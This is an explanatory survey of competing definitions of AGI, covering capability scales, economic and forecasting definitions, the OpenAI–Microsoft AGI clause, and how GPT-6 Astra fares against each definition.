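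Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, consider Levels of AGI a valuable starting point but argue that generality comes in degrees and is not a yes-or-no property. This is a fair criticism of a grid with two columns. AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, yet it shares a cell with Stockfish, which plays only chess. At the other end, a chatbot with a broad but patchy range shares a column with a system that can do nearly all human mental work. (Morris and colleagues do define generality as a range of tasks, so they could add columns without changing the definition.)

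Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use six grades of generality. They run from 0, for a system that can do nothing, through a single speciality, a family of related tasks, several different domains and most human cognitive domains, to 5 for all of them. They combine this scale with one for autonomy and two others, all graded from 0 to 5:

- *Efficacy* is how much a system can affect its environment, and how much that environment matters. Minor influence over the physical world counts as 3, the same as intermediate influence that works only through human intermediaries.
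- *Goal complexity* ranges from pursuing one simple aim directly to generating new goals and interpreting vague ones.

They apply the four scales to four systems:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

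The profile helps determine what kind of oversight a system needs. AlphaGo plays Go better than almost anyone, but it can't affect anything outside the game. A Waymo car is less general than a chatbot, but it can kill a pedestrian. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest closer monitoring as autonomy rises and stricter safety measures as efficacy rises. Complex goals make it harder to check whether a system is doing what people intended, and general systems may need rules that apply across many industries. A system's profile can also change when someone gives it new tools, so Kasirzadeh and Gabriel recommend reassessing it for each use.

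The profile has no separate scale for performance. ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have the same generality grade, although Claude was much better at many of the tasks they shared. The grades also depend on judgement. AlphaGo gets 1 for efficacy on the grounds that the rules of Go constrain it, but one could argue that it deserves 3, the grade for comprehensive control of a simulated environment, because it has near-total control over how its games end.

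Lassiter and Bent (2026) found in *Defining AI Agents* that "agent" still had no standard definition. Their five dimensions are autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, interaction with an environment, learning, and consistency over time. They do not include generality.

### OpenAI's stages and the OECD's indicators

In July 2024 OpenAI showed its staff a five-stage scale that orders AI systems by the role they could fill. The Decoder lists the stages as chatbots, "reasoners" that solve problems at a human level, agents that can take actions, innovators that can make inventions, and AI that can do the work of an entire organisation. OpenAI decides which stage it has reached, and Quartz reported that its executives put the company at the first stage and close to the second. OpenAI also planned to show the scale to investors, so it had an interest in how it rated itself.

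The stages need not arrive in order. A simple program can take actions on a computer without solving problems at a human level, and AlphaFold helps scientists make discoveries without being able to chat. It is also unclear where AGI falls among the stages. The Decoder matches the definition in OpenAI's charter to the fifth stage, while Fortune (2024) asked whether the fourth might be enough and where superintelligence would fit.

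The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, published a very different set of scales in 2025. Its *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* describes nine five-level scales, covering language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, metacognition, knowledge and memory, vision, manipulation of objects, and robotics. Each scale orders tasks by how hard they are for AI. Level 1 covers solved problems such as web search, and level 5 requires all aspects of the corresponding human ability.

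Outside experts assign the levels, using test results where they exist and their own judgement where they don't. Thirty-two experts wrote the supporting technical chapters and another 25 reviewed them. In ratings completed in November 2024, the experts put AI between levels 2 and 3 across the nine scales. A later OECD measure compares the ratings with the abilities each occupation requires, according to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*. The OECD does not present the result as a forecast of job losses.

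The OECD suggests that level 5 on all nine scales could serve as a benchmark for human-level general intelligence. But the ratings describe the best that AI as a whole can do, so nine specialised systems could each reach level 5 on a different scale without any of them being general. To test for AGI, evaluators would have to rate one system on every scale. To reach level 5 on all of them, that system would also need robotic skills, which Morris and colleagues do not require for AGI.

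The OECD criticises DeepMind's superhuman level, "outperforms 100% of humans", as abstract and hard to measure. The OECD's own top level has much the same problem, since nobody has a test for all aspects of creativity. A clearer advantage of the OECD's scales is that outside experts assign the grades. The OECD also admits that some of its scales compare AI with average people and others with experts, so a 3 on one scale may not be equivalent to a 3 on another.

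### The comparison with self-driving cars

Morris and colleagues hoped to give discussions of AGI a common vocabulary, as the levels of driving automation had done for self-driving cars. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) also compared OpenAI's levels to the driving scale. That scale, from the Society of Automotive Engineers, starts at level 0, where a person does all the driving. At level 2 the car combines several automated functions but the driver must stay engaged, and at level 3 the car drives itself in some conditions while the driver stays ready to take over. A level 4 car needs no human help in specified conditions, and a level 5 car needs none anywhere.

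The levels of driving automation are defined by who has to watch the road, not by how well the car drives. A level 4 car could in principle drive worse than a careful person. The scale therefore resembles the autonomy table much more than the grid of performance levels, since classifying a system as an expert AGI does not establish whether a person must supervise it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel make better use of the scale by adapting it for the autonomy part of their profile.

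Driving is also one task, and a manufacturer can list the conditions a car can handle, such as dry weather in a particular city. Nobody can make a similar list for "most cognitive tasks". The comparison does carry over to AGI in one respect, since people may have reasons to use less automation than is available. Morris and colleagues point out that people will still have reasons to drive themselves when level 5 cars are common, for example to take a driving test or because a sensor has failed.

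### "Most tasks", skilled adults and jagged systems

A general system reaches a level on the grid by meeting that level's standard on "most" cognitive tasks, but Morris and colleagues don't specify how many tasks count as "most". Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, and a system is expert at 60, competent at 30 and emerging at 10. If "most" means more than half, the system is an expert AGI. If it means at least 90%, the system is a competent AGI. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes a stricter kind of rule, in which a system must pass the threshold in every family of tasks. Under that rule, the system would be only an emerging AGI if its ten weakest tasks formed their own family.

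Morris and colleagues expect the share of tasks a system must pass to be very high but below 100%, since people are generally intelligent without being good at everything. But they also say that finding tasks people can typically do and a system cannot is enough to show that the system is not an AGI at a given level. By that standard, Walsh's tasks, which are trivial for an eight-year-old, could disqualify a system that passed nearly everything else. Morris and colleagues don't propose a benchmark, and they think any good one would have to keep adding tasks. As tasks are added, a system's level could fall even if the system hasn't changed.

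The comparison group matters just as much. If one adult in twenty can write computer programs, a machine that programs worse than all of them but better than everyone else is at the 95th percentile of adults, which sounds expert, but it ranks last among programmers. Morris and colleagues avoid this by counting only adults who have the relevant skill, but they don't always follow this rule. They call DALL-E 2 expert because its pictures are better than most people could draw. The result also depends on who counts as skilled. The median chess player is much weaker if the group includes everyone who knows the moves than if it includes only tournament players.

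Comparing machines with skilled adults also makes competent AGI harder to reach than its name suggests. A typical doctor is at the median for medicine but would be far below the median among lawyers, accountants or speakers of Finnish. A system that matches the median skilled adult in most fields has a far wider range of skills than any person, although Morris and colleagues think this level best matches many earlier ideas of AGI.

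A system with uneven abilities can still be given a single level, but that level describes it poorly. Morris and colleagues recommend that developers publish the mixture of levels behind the overall rating. In *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, Chojecki (2025) criticises existing ladders for describing levels without giving a way to measure where a system stands. Chojecki scores systems on ten dimensions, including planning, memory and economic output, and combines the scores with a weighted geometric mean, which penalises uneven systems.

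The penalty makes sense for an employer who wants to hand over a whole job, but it could mislead someone assessing risk. A system with expert hacking skills but almost no long-term memory would get a low total. Developers' capability thresholds avoid this problem because they don't depend on an overall level.

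## AGI defined by work, profit and effect on the economy

Companies, forecasters and economists often define advanced AI by the work it can do or by its effect on the economy. They can do this without a theory of intelligence or a list of mental faculties, but they still have to decide what counts as work, which people the machine must outperform, and whether it must actually have been given a job or only be able to do one.

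### The charter's "most economically valuable work"

OpenAI's charter, first published in 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The word "autonomous" excludes a program that only helps a lawyer work faster. The plural "systems" leaves open whether a thousand specialised programs, each good at one trade, would qualify together. "Humans" could mean ordinary workers or the best in each trade. The definition also sets no limit on what the systems cost.

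"Most" is the hardest word to apply. In a hypothetical economy, 60 cleaners earn $20,000 a year each and 40 lawyers earn $100,000 each. A system that outperforms every lawyer but can't clean covers 40% of the workers and about 77% of the wages, so it is AGI if we count wages but not if we count workers. If the system then does all the legal work for a tenth of the old price, that work is worth $400,000 out of a total of $1.6 million, or 25%. At the new prices, the system no longer does most of the economically valuable work, though its abilities haven't changed. To be usable, the definition needs a fixed date for valuing the work.

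People who restate OpenAI's definition often change it. In September 2026, 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese news article based on a Financial Times interview, reported Legg's view that GPT-6 Astra fell short of the definition, which the article describes as the ability to do most economically valuable *cognitive* work. OpenAI's charter doesn't limit the work to cognitive work, and it requires systems to outperform people, not just do the work. In the invented economy, leaving out physical work would remove the cleaners, and the legal AI system would then qualify as AGI by either count. Sarma and colleagues relax the performance requirement by accepting work "at or above human level". Neither change is unreasonable, but two people who both appeal to OpenAI's definition may be applying different ones.

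### High-level machine intelligence

Surveys of AI researchers have often used the term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) instead of AGI, and its meaning has also varied. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) used it for a machine able to do most jobs "at least as well as a typical human". If this means a typical person rather than a typical member of the profession, a machine could be very bad at surgery and still meet the standard for that job, because a typical person can't perform surgery.

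A 2016 survey, published as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), set a much higher standard for HLMI, which now required that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Grace, Stewart and colleagues kept this wording in their 2023 survey, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They told respondents to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, such as being eligible for jury service, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

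*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey, gives a more precise definition. Machines must collectively be able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do each task in 2019. The tasks come from O*NET, a US database of occupations. The list of tasks, the share, the comparison group and the date supply most of what the charter leaves out. The word "collectively" means that many specialised machines can qualify together.

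Survey respondents had to ignore tasks that law or culture restricts to people. If governments reserved for people the tasks that machines do worst, the remaining tasks would be easier for machines, and they could reach 90% without improving.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and other forecasters. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform 90th-percentile professionals, judged by their performance in 2025. It must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

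### Transformative AI

In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, defined *transformative AI* by its consequences instead of its abilities, as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. According to Sarma and colleagues, forecasters often measure this as a tenfold acceleration in economic growth, or as the automation of a substantial share of mental work. If growth rose from 3% to 30% a year, the time an economy takes to double would fall from about 23 years to less than three.

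The definition of transformative AI does not require generality. Narrow systems for designing drugs, chips and robots could be transformative together, while a system with every human ability might not be if hardly anyone used it. The definition suits planners who care about the size of the upheaval and not what kind of machine causes it. But nobody can confirm that an AI system is transformative until the change is under way, so the definition is a poor trigger for precautions.

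The growth version also leaves out disasters, which matter a great deal for risk. If someone used AI to cause a devastating pandemic, the change could be as large as the industrial revolution, but the economy would shrink. Karnofsky's wording would cover this case.

### From ability to growth

A machine's ability to do a job affects employment only if an employer acts on it. Suppose a system translates better than the ten translators at an agency. The agency might dismiss all ten, keep them to check the system's output while it takes on many more clients, or change nothing because its clients insist on human translators. The system's ability is the same in every case, but it replaces workers only in the first. The economy could well grow more in the second, because the agency produces more.

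Even very widespread use might not produce growth on the scale of transformative AI. Suppose every product takes one hour of work that a machine can do and one hour that only a person can do. If the machine's hour becomes free and instant, the same workforce can make at most twice as much. That doubling would happen once, whereas growth of 30% a year more than doubles output every three years. A system could therefore outperform people at half of all work, or somewhat more, without being transformative. The limit on output disappears if machines become able to do the other hour too.

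The definitions differ most clearly when a very capable system goes unused. For example, a system might do every job better than any person and be cheap to run, but be illegal to sell or use. Or it might be legal but cost ten times as much per hour as a human worker.

| Definition | Cheap but illegal | Legal but ten times the cost |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Qualifies | Qualifies, unless "outperform" includes price |
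| Müller and Bostrom's HLMI | Qualifies | Qualifies |
| Grace and colleagues' HLMI | Qualifies | Fails, because it must be cheaper than people |
| Forecasting Research Institute's AGI | Fails, because nobody can buy it | Fails, because the limit is five times |
| Transformative AI | Fails while nobody uses it | Depends on whether enough buyers find it worth the price |

The last cell is uncertain because a high price rules out only some uses. A café wouldn't pay ten times a waiter's wage for a better waiter, but a drug company might pay ten times a chemist's wage for a chemist better than any alive. A system could be too expensive to meet Grace and colleagues' definition and still change the world through research.

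In "Levels of AGI", Morris and colleagues favor definitions based on a system's potential rather than its deployment. This seems right for safety, because thieves could steal an illegal system or its owner could use it in secret, and economic statistics would not show either beforehand. Sarma and colleagues recommend that safety and security measures respond to capabilities, while policies on jobs and education, where there is more time to observe, can follow the economic evidence.

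### How wording moved the 2023 forecasts

Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Respondents forecast each milestone by giving three years, each paired with the probability that the milestone would be reached by then. The survey team fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The averaged curve for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) reached 50% in 2047.

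The survey's forecast probability of "full automation of labour" reached 50% in 2116. The survey defined this as the point when, for any occupation, machines could do the work better and more cheaply than people. Respondents were again asked to consider feasibility, not adoption.

The 69-year gap is hard to justify, because occupations consist of tasks. Machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, so full automation should come no later than HLMI. Sarma and colleagues describe full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, which would explain the gap, but the survey's wording rules this out. Grace and colleagues think that some respondents may have read it that way regardless. They don't know the real cause, and suggest several others:

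- Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption.
- Some people may think of physical work when they imagine automating an occupation, but not when they imagine automating a task.
- Before the question on full automation, respondents estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named an occupation they expected to be among the last to go. Thinking about particular jobs may have made them more cautious.

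(The kind of occupation they named most often was computer and mathematical work, which is close to their own.)

The 2016 survey also found a gap. Its forecasts gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2061 and a 50% chance of full automation by 2138.

Forecasts depended on how the question was asked, even when the definition stayed the same. Half of the respondents gave the years by which they thought a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached. The others gave the probability of reaching it by fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. The first group gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years, and the second within 34 years. The published date of 2047 combines both groups' answers, and Grace and colleagues do not know which version of the question produces more accurate forecasts.

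The forecast date for HLMI had moved 13 years closer since the 2022 survey, over a period that included the launch of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Changing the form of the question shifted the date by more than that, and changing "tasks" to "occupations" shifted it by much more. An AGI date is therefore not very informative without the exact question that respondents answered.

### Forecasts made in 2026

The 2023 figures are out of date, and the main forecasts from 2026 refer to several different milestones. In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when AGI, as the institute defined it, would exist and more than half of the panel would agree that it did. The panel included "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting events.

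Legg has long forecast *minimal AGI*, meaning AI that can do the kinds of mental tasks people can typically do. 凤凰网 reported in September that he still gave it a 50% chance by 2028. In November he raised his estimate to a provisional 65% before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario "AI 2027", uses two other milestones. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, define the first, a *superhuman AI researcher*, as arriving roughly when an AI company would rather rely only on automated researchers than have the world's best human researchers without any AI. The second, *top-expert-dominating AI*, is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks.

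| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI as the institute defines it | Median of 2050, if it comes before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | Median of 2047, if it comes before 2100 |
| Legg, November | Minimal AGI | 65% before 2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown |
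| Lifland and colleagues, November | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 |

The 50% chance of AGI by 2050 assumes that AGI comes before 2100. The median expert gave an 80% chance that it would, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is nearer 40% than 50%. Experts put the conditional chance at 75% by 2065. If that chance rises in a straight line between 2050 and 2065, the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057. This estimate is rough, since medians from a panel don't combine exactly, but it suggests that leaving out the condition makes AGI look about seven years closer. The institute also gives a second definition in a footnote, which uses top human performance as the standard and sets no limit on price.

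Some of the differences in the table arise because the forecasts are for different milestones. A superhuman AI researcher could exist inside one company in 2027 while most jobs elsewhere were unchanged, so the 2027 forecast doesn't contradict a late date for AI that can do every kind of office work.

Different definitions can't explain the whole gap, though. Top-expert-dominating AI requires more skill than the institute's AGI, because it has to beat the best experts, not just 90th-percentile professionals. Yet Lifland and colleagues forecast it around two decades earlier. The institute's requirements about price, commercial availability and majority agreement might delay its milestone by some years, but hardly by twenty.

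Most of the remaining difference probably comes from disagreement about how fast AI is improving, particularly how much AI now speeds up AI research. Lifland and colleagues changed their forecast mainly because METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI's help. Less than three months earlier, even in the most aggressive version of their forecasting model, the chance of such a speed-up by November was less than 4%. The institute's panel had answered half a year before the revised forecast, without this evidence.

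### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI and Microsoft had billions of dollars at stake in the definition of AGI. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. Willison (2026) explains in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that achieving AGI would have ended Microsoft's commercial rights to the technology.

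Under the original provision, OpenAI's board would decide whether the company had achieved AGI, according to the website AI Productivity. This gave the decision to the party that stood to gain from it. The charter's definition would not have constrained the board much, since "most" can be interpreted in many ways.

A later, unpublished agreement from 2023 reportedly set a financial condition for AGI. The Information reported on it in December 2024, based on documents that OpenAI had given investors. According to Willison's account, AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, including Microsoft, which was about $100 billion in total.

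This makes sense as protection for investors, who would keep their access until the technology could pay them everything they were due, but it is a poor description of a machine. A narrow system that designed extremely profitable drugs could pass, while systems that could do any human job might fail if three rival companies all had them and competition pushed prices down so far that none earned $100 billion. The test was also less objective than it looks, because it referred to the *ability* to generate profits. Unless the companies waited for the money to arrive, someone would have had to forecast OpenAI's sales.

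On 28 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* that an independent panel of experts would now verify any declaration of AGI. Until AGI, Microsoft would have exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and only its cloud service, Azure, could offer other companies' software direct access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, but would make the payments over a longer period.

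Under the same agreement, a declaration of AGI would harm Microsoft less, because it kept its rights to models and products through 2032, including models developed after AGI. OpenAI still had reasons to want a declaration and Microsoft to resist one, so an outside panel was a better judge than OpenAI's board. But the announcement did not name the panel's members or give the definition they were supposed to apply.

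The contract remained important while OpenAI's leaders lost interest in the term "AGI". The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive, called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025. Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, instead aimed for a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and planned to define what that meant when the time came.

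On 27 February 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and new partners, including Amazon. In a joint statement the same day, OpenAI and Microsoft said that the contract's definition of AGI and the procedure for verifying AGI had not changed (OpenAI, 2026). They did not publish the definition, so outsiders still could not tell whether the profit test applied.

Two months later, on 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced an agreement with Microsoft that uses dates and a sum of money to set the limits that AGI used to set. OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage and up to a total cap. The announcement does not mention AGI, and Willison concluded from the phrase about technology progress that the AGI clause no longer applied.

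The clause ended before anyone tested it. OpenAI had not declared AGI under it, and no panel had ruled on a declaration. The Decoder, citing The Information, reports that the companies renegotiated because OpenAI planned to offer products through Amazon's cloud service, which Microsoft feared would breach the Azure contract. Their dispute was about who could sell the models, so the end of the clause does not prove that AGI is impossible to define, and it is not evidence about how close those models were to AGI or how well independent experts could have judged them.

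The history is better evidence of what people want from a definition once money depends on it. The profit test and the panel both gave Microsoft some protection against OpenAI declaring AGI when it suited OpenAI, and neither describes AI itself. Two companies with opposed interests had to agree on these terms, which complicates critics' charge that economic definitions serve the companies that write them.

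OpenAI's charter still commits the company to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Legg's 65% is higher, but it is for an easier milestone than the charter's and does not refer to any one project. The charter sets no date and names no panel, so OpenAI would have to judge a rival's chances, values and attention to safety, and decide what "most economically valuable work" means. It has a commercial interest in every answer. In April 2026 Altman published new principles for the company, which put less emphasis on a future AGI than the charter does, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

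## One 2026 model judged by the rival definitions

GPT-6 Astra is a useful test case because, within days of its release, well-informed people looking at the same published results disagreed about whether it was AGI.

### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, and Brockman ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. The AGI Society quotes him as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

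Brockman was vaguer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He called AGI a "blurry thing" and guessed that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold. The closest he came to a criterion was a system that can learn from its user and adapt to their needs.

His colleagues gave different answers. According to Huxiu, Altman had told *TIME* a week earlier that OpenAI was not quite at AGI, but would have an internal system he'd call AGI by the end of the year. At about the same time, Mark Chen, the chief research officer, estimated that the company was 80% of the way there. Information Age reports that Altman also called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast and saw no significance in declaring it.

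Huang wrote on 6 September that AGI had arrived, credited Astra, and promised 400,000 more of Nvidia's processors, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). He had already said "We've achieved AGI" in March, when he cited the popularity of AI agents, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. He can hardly have meant the same thing by AGI both times, since he gave two different dates for its arrival.

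According to Fortune (2026), Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and asked whether Huang had a financial incentive. Huang does have one, because Astra was trained on Nvidia's chips. That is a good reason to check his claim, but it isn't evidence that the claim is false.

### Crediting the right model

Neither Brockman nor Huang had named a test, so the AGI Society compared Astra's results with the tests researchers had proposed, from Alan Turing's conversation test to ARC-AGI-3. It found no generally accepted test for AGI and noted that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the proposed dimensions.

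It also warned against crediting Astra with the work of other models. Within days of the claims, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Astra did impressive work in putting the proof into a form that a computer could check, but a more capable internal model had found it. Someone could count both contributions under OpenAI's charter, which refers to "systems" in the plural. The claim would then be about OpenAI's models as a group, whereas Huang's was about Astra.

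The AGI Society doesn't entirely follow its own advice. For Turing's test and one other, it relies on evidence from earlier GPT models, though it labels this clearly. A new model usually has its predecessors' abilities, but each model still needs to be checked for them.

The same mistake can happen with two setups of one model. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the consultancy Forrester, presents Astra's 62.7% score on ARC-AGI-3 and its writing of its own software tools as results of the same test. ARC Prize saw the tool-writing in a separate setup, where Astra could run code. The people in the human comparison had no such help.

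### The verdicts

The table includes two standards that earlier sections don't describe. One comes from a 2023 essay in which Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig of Stanford University argued that the language models of the time were already AGI. The other is a list of ten tasks that Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, chose for a bet (described in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*).

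| Definition | Evidence about Astra | Verdict, September 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success across environments (Legg and Hutter) | Near-perfect play in unfamiliar games | Probably above earlier models; no line marks AGI | A wider sample of environments and agreed weights |
| Learning efficiency (Chollet, ARC Prize) | Fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels | Met for small games, unproven for "any skill" | Evidence from other skills; a measure of built-in knowledge |
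| Human ability profile (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Only indirect: GPT-5 scored 57% | Unproven, and doubtful because of memory | A score for Astra on all ten abilities |
| DeepMind's levels | Excellent mathematics, uneven office work | At least emerging AGI; competent AGI is plausible | Comparisons with skilled adults on most kinds of task |
| Economic work (OpenAI's charter) | 59.3% and 41.4% on two tests of professional and office tasks | Unproven | Human results on the same tasks, and their share of the economy |
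| Open-ended language ability (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig) | It handles a huge range of requests | AGI, as were the models of 2023 | Nothing |
| Eight of ten hard tasks (Marcus and Brundage) | Partial evidence on two tasks | Not met, according to Marcus | A ruling by the judges |

### Games, memory and learning

The best evidence for Astra under a demanding definition is how it played ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize found that, with the adapter that preserves its reasoning, Astra used on average 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline. Astra also invented a compact shorthand for each game to record positions, rules and planned moves. Gaining skill from little experience in this way counts toward intelligence under Chollet's definition.

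However, Astra doesn't retain what it learns, whereas a person who learns a game can still play it days later. Forrester points out that the learning ends with the session, and Huxiu notes that Astra discards its notation instead of building on it in later tasks.

Stratechery's interviewer asked Brockman whether AGI would require a model that keeps learning. Brockman thought it a mere detail whether a system stores memories in its network or in written notes, as long as it behaves like something that can learn. Researchers could narrow this disagreement by having Astra learn a game, giving it back its notes a month later, and comparing it with people returning after the same break. If Astra did as well as they did, any remaining objection would be to how it stores what it learned.

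The games are weaker evidence of how Astra would score on Legg and Hutter's measure, because they are a tiny and unusual sample of the environments it covers. People designed them for other people to play, and none of them involves chance. Astra probably outranks its predecessors under most sensible weightings of the environments. But the measure produces a score without a threshold, so it can't support either Brockman's yes or Walsh's no.

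### Human profiles and DeepMind's levels

GPT-5 scored lowest on storing long-term memories in the profile by Hendrycks and colleagues. Astra probably falls short of their definition for the same reason, however well it does on the other nine abilities, unless a grader accepts saved notes as memory.

The grid in *Levels of AGI* (2023) is easier to satisfy. Competent AGI has to match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, and Astra does far better than that in some fields. It scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. But a test score doesn't show how a model ranks against skilled adults unless their scores are known too. Astra's 41.4% on AutomationBench would be above the median if the typical skilled office worker scored 35%, and far below it if that worker scored 90%.

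Morris and colleagues also expect a general system to know when to ask for help. Huxiu describes an OpenAI demonstration in which the task was to build a job-search website for someone changing careers. The previous model worked for 13 minutes and 15 seconds without asking a question and delivered a finished site. Astra stopped after 20 seconds to ask which industry the person was moving into. Asking was the right behaviour, but a single example picked by the developer can't show how often Astra does it.

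Reliability could also change the rating. According to Huxiu, Astra can complete tasks of up to 12 hours alone with a 50% success rate, but only up to 70 minutes with an 80% success rate. The grid doesn't specify which rate to use. An employer who can check the result and try again may accept 50%, but someone filing a court document will want much better than 80%.

Forrester also calls Astra "competent AGI", but means something different by the term. In August 2025, it defined AGI as software that autonomously pursues goals across domains by learning skills, collaborating and building tools, and described four stages, the first of which is "competent". Forrester deserves credit for publishing its criteria a year before Astra. But its first stage requires only effective work "within a specific domain under close supervision", which is neither general nor autonomous, so a system can reach that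 stage without meeting Forrester's own definition of AGI.

### Paid work

The AGI Society lists several of OpenAI's own results on practical work. Besides the two in the table (59.3% is for Agents' Last Exam), Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use. Scores above or below 50%, such as 59.3% and 41.4%, don't show whether Astra meets the word "most" in OpenAI's charter. The tests are not a representative sample of the economy, and they leave out physical work, which the charter counts. The charter also requires a system to outperform people, not to finish more than half of its tasks.

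The Forecasting Research Institute's definition is stricter. Astra meets its requirement that customers can buy the system, but these results fall far short of showing that it meets the other requirements.

Real jobs are also messier than tests. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. Experimenters have tried to measure this gap by having AI managers run real businesses. Huxiu mentions an AI-run shop in San Francisco that fell behind on its rent, approved leave too readily and lost $62,000 in four months. But the shop opened before Astra's release, and the AGI Society's warning against judging one model by another's successes applies equally to failures.

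Huxiu notes that most of the favourable accounts of Astra at work came from people with early access or ties to OpenAI. OpenAI discloses in footnotes that it edited its demonstrations, in one case cutting an operation from 2 minutes 54 seconds to 15 seconds. The edited footage can show that Astra is able to do a task, but not how often it succeeds.

### The ten tasks

Marcus and Brundage made their bet in December 2024. If AI can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity; if not, Brundage will give $20,000. They describe four tasks as within the reach of ordinary adults, two as expert work and four as near the limit of the most proficient people:

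- *Ordinary adults:* follow a new film, including its twists and jokes; understand a new novel in the same way; write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts; learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
- *Experts:* write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description.
- *The most proficient:* write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

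Ten separate systems would not count, though developers may tailor a system to a task at modest cost. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks so that the bet would not depend on progress in robotics.

Forrester objects that several of these tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. The threshold of eight supports this, because only six tasks fall outside the hardest group and a system therefore needs at least two from that group. Converting proofs could be one, but the other would have to be a book, screenplay or discovery of prize-winning quality, so hardly any human could pass. Marcus and Brundage reasonably call eight successes "strong evidence" of generality, but a system that managed seven could still be as general as a person.

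When Astra came out, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of the ten tasks, according to a quotation in the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*. An anonymous summary, *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived Following OpenAI's Astra Release*, reports that he credited Astra with one or two after Huang's post. The most likely two seem to be learning video games and converting proofs. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are relevant to the first, though the benchmark's games are far simpler than most commercial ones. Its work on the Navier–Stokes proof is relevant to the second, for which Marcus and Brundage suggest requiring success on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics.

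### Facts and words

The right tests would settle some of these disagreements, such as whether Astra will fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do, as Walsh predicts, and whether it outperforms accountants at accounting.

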